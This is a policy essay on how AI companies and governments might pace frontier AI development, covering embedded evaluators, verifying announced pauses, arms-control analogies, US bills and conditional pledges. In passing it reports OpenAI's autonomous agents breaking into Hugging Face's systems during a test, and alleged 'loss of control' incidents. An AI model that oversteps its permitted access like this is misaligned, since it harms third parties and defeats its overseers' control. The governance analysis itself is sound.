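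These terms offer real access, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors. But he points out that none of the four has the job Amodei described as central, checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The engagements also expire, so OpenAI can end most of the scrutiny by not renewing them. It says it intends to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027.

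OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. The three say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Their dismissals could also make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

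### Monitors without the state behind them

Anthropic compares its scheme with banking, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks it fails altogether. The government requires banks to accept supervisors, under threat of heavy fines. Without such a requirement and threat, he argues, independent monitors become captives of the industry they monitor, especially where there is a lot of money.

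One mechanism he describes is pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around 400,000 dollars a year, and evaluators who work alongside its staff with the same skills for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. If the companies' backers paid evaluators comparable salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to watch. METR avoids the more direct form of dependence by taking no payment for its assessments and living on donations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and needs their cooperation to do its work.

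Karpf's comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed in 2001. The example shows something slightly different from what he wants. American law required Enron to have an independent auditor, but Enron chose the auditor and paid it about 52 million dollars in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The legal requirement did not help much while the company could choose and reward its own monitor, and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own monitors.

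State backing gives bank examiners powers that METR lacks. Examiners can demand any record, order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its managers, and the bank cannot send them away. They still sometimes fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, and the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not pressed hard enough to get the problems fixed. Examiners must also keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR can publish and so warn the public about dangers it has no power to stop.

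The number of reviewers also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because just reading what employees read would take up most of their time. One investigation gives his argument some support. After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

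Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, so he and Karpf disagree mainly about whether a voluntary version is worth much in the meantime and whether the industry should help write the rules. Six companies committed in the White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but for now that commitment is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. Governments can still sue after the event, and a company can contest a lawsuit but cannot let it lapse like a voluntary commitment. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

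### Checking an announced pause

Anthropic's November delay is hard for outsiders to inspect, because they would have to observe something that did not happen. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the day training begins either. Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in its share prospectus would carry legal risk. But the prospectus describes a delay of "more than a month", which doesn't give anyone a date to check.

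The share price is also inconclusive. It rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, which might suggest that investors expected the delay to do little damage. But index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

The company's 14-day wait is even harder to check, because the same experiment can often advance both capabilities and the safety work that the rule exempts. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a project counts as capabilities or safety work. Tech Trenches objects that he does not say who will check the 14 days, or whether anyone will record which jobs used the new model. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", by which he meant that Congress should pass a law.

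The embedded METR team could answer much of this complaint if Anthropic gave it the task. Evaluators would need to see the training schedule before the company announced a delay. Even then, a company that expected to start on 10 January could write down 22 November and later announce a seven-week pause without delaying any work. An evaluator could catch this by checking whether the data, chips and staff had been ready in November. For the 14-day rule, evaluators could inspect the company's computing cluster logs and sample the projects that claimed the safety exemption. Outsiders would then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR does not sell the model. OpenAI has given none of its four assessors a comparable task, so outsiders must take OpenAI's word for how long its September pause lasted and what it covered.

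## Turning one actor's restraint into rules for everyone

Even if METR confirmed every day of Anthropic's delay, Google and OpenAI would remain free to carry on. Turning one actor's restraint into a rule that binds others usually takes five steps. The actor announces what it is giving up, others match it, the parties write down their obligations, someone checks that they comply, and violators face penalties.

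Protection of the ozone layer went through all five. In 1978 the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that destroy ozone, from most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway did much the same, but the larger European producers held out, and world production began to grow again as manufacturers found other uses. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for cutting production. Members report each year what they make and trade, and they may not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement. A country that refused to join would have lost suppliers and customers, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

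Most attempts stall partway. An announcement of restraint achieves little if nobody can tell what would violate it. The first parties to match it tend to be those that never planned to do what it rules out, while those with the most to gain from doing so wait. Each party to the negotiations wants a definition that exempts its own programme, and legislatures can refuse to ratify the agreed text. Governments and companies resist inspection because it exposes their secrets. Penalties are the hardest step because the most likely offenders are often too powerful for the others to punish.

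### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon promised that the United States would never use biological weapons, even in retaliation. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the promise to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The reasoning against biological weapons was mainly military. Henry Kissinger's staff ran a review for the White House in 1969. The case against the weapons was that germs take days to disable an enemy, a change of wind can carry them the wrong way, and nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered the president saying he would answer germs with nuclear weapons. Politics also played a part. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and critics were attacking the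 use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

The weapons worked in trials. Near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific in 1965, germs sprayed from an aircraft infected monkeys on barges many miles downwind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive research. But a germ that could devastate a city added little to an arsenal that could already destroy every Soviet city. Matthew Meselson offered another reason to give up the weapons, arguing that the United States had the most to lose if they became cheap and common.

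Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped this condition, and in August the two superpowers presented identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and came into force in March 1975. Nixon's renunciation had made it easy for the United States to agree, because it could sign without giving up anything more.

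The convention's members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The definition depends on purpose because the same fermenters can make a vaccine or a weapon. But inspectors cannot see purpose, and the convention does not provide for inspections. An early British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. Under the final text, a member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this partly because Moscow would not have agreed to inspections, and partly because they thought a nuclear power could tolerate cheating.

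The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and around 1973, the year after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders approved a large new programme. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, some of them trying to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months of war.

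In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team confirmed in 1994 that the spores had come from the plant, by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of it on a single day. Russia agreed in 1992 to let British and American experts visit its laboratories, but the visits soon stopped and the military sites stayed closed. In the 1990s governments negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United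 States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American secrets without catching cheats.

Historians disagree about how Nixon's decision affected Soviet thinking. By several accounts, including Alibek's, Soviet officials assumed that the renunciation was a trick and that the Americans were continuing their work in secret. In "Polyakov's Run" (2000), the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that American intelligence had used a double agent to convince Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. If so, American intelligence was undermining the reassurance that the rest of the government was offering.

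A rival explanation is that the Soviet programme would have grown whether or not Nixon had renounced biological weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), stress the role of molecular biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that the country was falling behind. The promise of military uses also brought money to a science that the state had long suppressed.

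The evidence does not settle the question, because few of the relevant Soviet records are open. It does count against the idea that American restraint caused the Soviet programme, which was decades older, or that restraint alone would end it. By Kydd's logic, Moscow could learn little from the announcement, because a hostile America could also have scrapped weapons it had little use for. Moscow could have learned more from inspections, but they would also have exposed its own laboratories.

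### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile fired from the ground. The strike left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station took shelter in their spacecraft. When China destroyed a satellite in 2007, it left more than 3,000 pieces. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008 and India did so in 2019, both at lower altitudes, where debris falls back to Earth sooner.

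On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and asked other countries to make the same promise. The United States had more satellites to protect than any other country, and it had already shown that it could hit one. It kept its missiles, and it could still test them by firing at an empty point in space.

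Canada joined the commitment in May 2022, followed by New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France before the end of the year. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. The rest of the European Union, Norway and Costa Rica had joined by late 2023, bringing the total to 37 states.

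Russian and Chinese diplomats objected that the pledge does not stop anyone from building, keeping or using anti-satellite weapons, so a country that has finished its tests gives up very little. Reagan's officials made much the same objection to Gorbachev's first halt to nuclear tests. Russia and China prefer a treaty they proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which would ban weapons placed in orbit. The United States replies that nobody could verify such a ban and that it would not cover ground-launched missiles, the kind Russia and China had tested.

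By 2026 the pledge had not become a treaty. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States has made the pledge. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space is due to continue until 2028, but it works by consensus, so Russia or China can block any text. No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the four years after Russia's test, though such tests were rare before the pledge too.

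The pledge not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests hardly needs inspectors, because any country with good radar can see a satellite break up, but the countries whose tests people fear have not made it. The Biological Weapons Convention has the opposite problem, because almost every country has joined, including those people fear, but none has to accept inspections.

### A petition from inside the laboratories

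AI companies have so far made many announcements but done only a little to match one another's restraint. In late July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,224 of their employees, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. It does not call for a slowdown itself. thezvi reprints counts of 546 signatories from Anthropic (almost 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent), and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory (about 2 percent). The percentages are rough because they rely on LinkedIn for company sizes.

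Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signers, and both companies endorsed the statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start domestically, with openness about what companies train and use internally, since voters cannot decide how fast AI should advance if they do not know how fast it is advancing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement understated the danger. So many people probably signed because the statement was modest enough that even someone who thought a slowdown premature could support having the tools for one ready.

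### Amodei's five principles

Amodei called for stricter rules as AI models became more powerful. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough and proposed regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release.

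His November essay goes further, because it covers what companies do before they release anything. He proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
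3. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The government could stop the training or use of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

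Under the fourth principle, a company that finished a model on 1 March would have to wait until at least 30 April, and perhaps 30 May, before using it to build its successor. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests the wait would delay the most dangerous capabilities by a few months.

Amodei welcomed the White House accord, but he argues that voluntary promises are inadequate because one company backing out is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. Anthropic gave the same weakest-link explanation for dropping its own promise to pause. Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, so that American companies have room to move more slowly.

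Supporters of a slowdown disagree with him mostly about the fifth principle. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), argue that nobody yet knows how to tell reliably how dangerous a model will be, so a regulator that must judge each model would end up giving companies "a stamp of approval" while they carried on. Anthropic's trouble with its own threshold for automated research supports this objection. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Inspectors could check such a cap by counting chips, which is much easier than measuring danger.

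A cap would become less effective as better methods let researchers do more with the same chips, and regulators would have to decide which computing jobs count as research. Lifland accepts that the government's judgements will be disputed, but he still thinks it should be able to block models because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks they impose on others. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, objects that progress could still speed up dramatically under waits this short.

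### OpenAI's alternative

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman backed a federal framework but said companies should not wait for legislation or an "anti-trust exemption" before acting, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He added that "pacing" does not mean "stopping". He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before each large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. He said other developers should learn from this and set standards of their own.

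The shared standards and limits that he and Brockman proposed on 30 November come close to Amodei's fifth principle. The larger difference is Amodei's waiting period, which would slow a company whether or not it thought its model safe. A safety case slows a company only when the argument for safety fails, and at present the company that wants to go ahead both writes and judges that argument. Amodei's rule is cruder, but a company would find it much harder to argue its way out of.

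### The bills before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. Two other proposals take a different approach.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
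|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Lori Trahan | Require audits and incident reports, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Put government evaluators inside companies, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow |
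| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Make companies able to shut their systems down, and let the Homeland Security Department order it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence permanently, and pause advanced development until federal rules exist |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's fifth principle and has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes her as saying that people's safety should never depend "on a company's promise". But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it next spring, those measures would begin in late 2028, about two years after Anthropic said it had crossed its threshold for accelerated AI research.

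Rules that bind every company are hard to draft. Lieu and Moran introduced the kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Its penalties are more serious, at up to 20 million dollars a day for a company that defies an emergency order. That is roughly a seventh of OpenAI's daily revenue, based on about 50 billion dollars a year.

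Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump could veto whatever passes, and in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Overriding a veto would take every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear agreement on which ideas belong in a final bill.

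The administration accepts some oversight, however. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the administration already does, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But the president resists legislation that could slow the industry.

California may move sooner. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, describes recommendations from the governor's office that would let the state shut down a model in an emergency and cap the computing power a company may use for AI research done by AI. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on the recommendations. Most leading American developers are based in the state and could not move their researchers quickly, so a state law could work almost like a national one. It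 would not apply to Chinese developers, and companies could challenge it in court.

### Whether the leader's rules protect the leader

When a dominant company proposes rules for its industry, its rivals suspect that it has written them for its own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture when an industry comes to control its own regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes the charge against Amodei in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that when rules are made for companies that can afford large legal teams, the incumbents write them and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it.

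Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs 50 million dollars a year, it takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns 50 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns 100 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as the kill-switch bill does. It covers only systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train, and it has a separate revenue test of 500 million for companies that offer a system to others. But a company just over the revenue threshold would still spend about 10 percent of its revenue on compliance.

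Whether pacing rules favour the leader depends on how Congress writes them. A cap of 10 percent of each company's chips would favour the leader, since a company with a million chips could use 100,000 for AI research and a company with 200,000 could use only 20,000. The waiting period would favour followers, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that is only catching up might escape it, and one that is two months behind could draw level while the leader waited.

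Amodei replies that he is asking for minimum rules, which states could exceed, and that a company obeying them would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes both passages and agrees with them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted protection from lawsuits and state laws would be unlikely to ask Congress to withhold it.

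Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic's lobbyists have asked for exactly that. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill they have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, and says it could easily prove him wrong by supporting one. This is a fair test, and the three bills in Congress give Anthropic the chance to do so. Its support for the state laws of 2025 counts in its favour, though those laws required much less of it.

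A rule can also be good even if it serves its sponsor's interests. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986, when it hoped to sell substitutes that its smaller competitors lacked. The limits that followed still helped protect the ozone layer.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

American competition law makes it risky for companies to write such rules among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts treat some of these, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. If three developers agreed to release no new model for six months, their customers would have to keep paying for the old ones, and to outsiders the developers would look like a cartel.

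Good intentions are a poor defence in competition law. In the 1970s the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry could not claim an exception by arguing that competition was dangerous. A company that loses such a case can owe its customers three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the worst offences. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, named competition law as one of the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

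Companies still have lawful ways to restrain themselves. They may lobby together for a law that binds them all, since the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, and once a law requires a pause they can obey it without any agreement among themselves. Each may adopt a rival's safety standard on its own judgement, which is probably what Altman has in mind when he says nobody should wait for an exemption. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements and give the companies that join them a defence against competition-law claims. All of these options either need the government or leave each company free to change its mind.

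### Pledges that wait for others

A company that fears being the only one to hold back can promise to hold back once enough others have made the same promise. Such a pledge depends on a public list of signatures, whereas Anthropic's commitments that are conditional on competitors' safeguards depend on the company's own opinion of its rivals.

Suppose there are five companies. Each one that holds back gives up 6, and its restraint is worth 2 to every company, including itself.

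| Companies holding back | Result for each that holds back | Result for each that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | n/a |

If one company makes an unconditional pledge, it loses 4 and the others gain 8 between them. The others have no reason to follow, because joining leaves a company 4 worse off however many have already joined.

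Now suppose that each company is offered a pledge that takes effect only if all five sign. Each company ends with 4 if they all sign and with 0 otherwise. Signing can never hurt a company, because the pledge won't bind it unless the others are bound too, and refusing no longer lets it profit from the others' restraint.

The weakness is that any one company can block the arrangement. Some may refuse for reasons the table leaves out, such as not believing in the danger. If each company has an independent 90 percent chance of being willing, all five are willing 59 percent of the time and at least four are willing 92 percent of the time, so a pledge that needs only four signatures is much more likely to succeed. If only four held back, they would end with 2 each and the fifth with 8, a total of 16, compared with 20 if all five held back. Weighted by these probabilities, the pledge for four is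 worth about 14.7 to the group and the pledge for five about 11.8. But with a threshold of four, every company would prefer to be the one left out, so they may all wait for others to sign.

Treaties have used both designs. The Montreal Protocol took effect once it had been ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption. The consumption requirement mattered because eleven small countries could not have protected the ozone layer. The nuclear test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and after thirty years it is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of them. A pledge among AI developers would work better if it took effect at a set share of computing power rather than a set number of signatures, since four small companies could otherwise bring it into force while Google continued development.

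A conditional pledge is also weaker evidence of sincerity than an unconditional one. A company that is sure the threshold will never be met can sign for the publicity and give up nothing. Anthropic's six-week delay was small, but it did not depend on anyone else agreeing. An actor can combine the two approaches by taking a modest step alone, which makes it easier to believe its promise to take a much larger one if others join.

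Competition law complicates even this. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American company that printed newspaper coupons, told investors on a public call how it would price if its only rival stopped pursuing its customers, and what it would do if the rival didn't. The Federal Trade Commission treated the statement as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A public promise to pause if Google and OpenAI do has a similar conditional form, though its purpose is different. The companies would face much less legal risk if a federal agency drew up the pledge, collected signatures and announced when there were enough, under a law that exempted signatories from antitrust liability.
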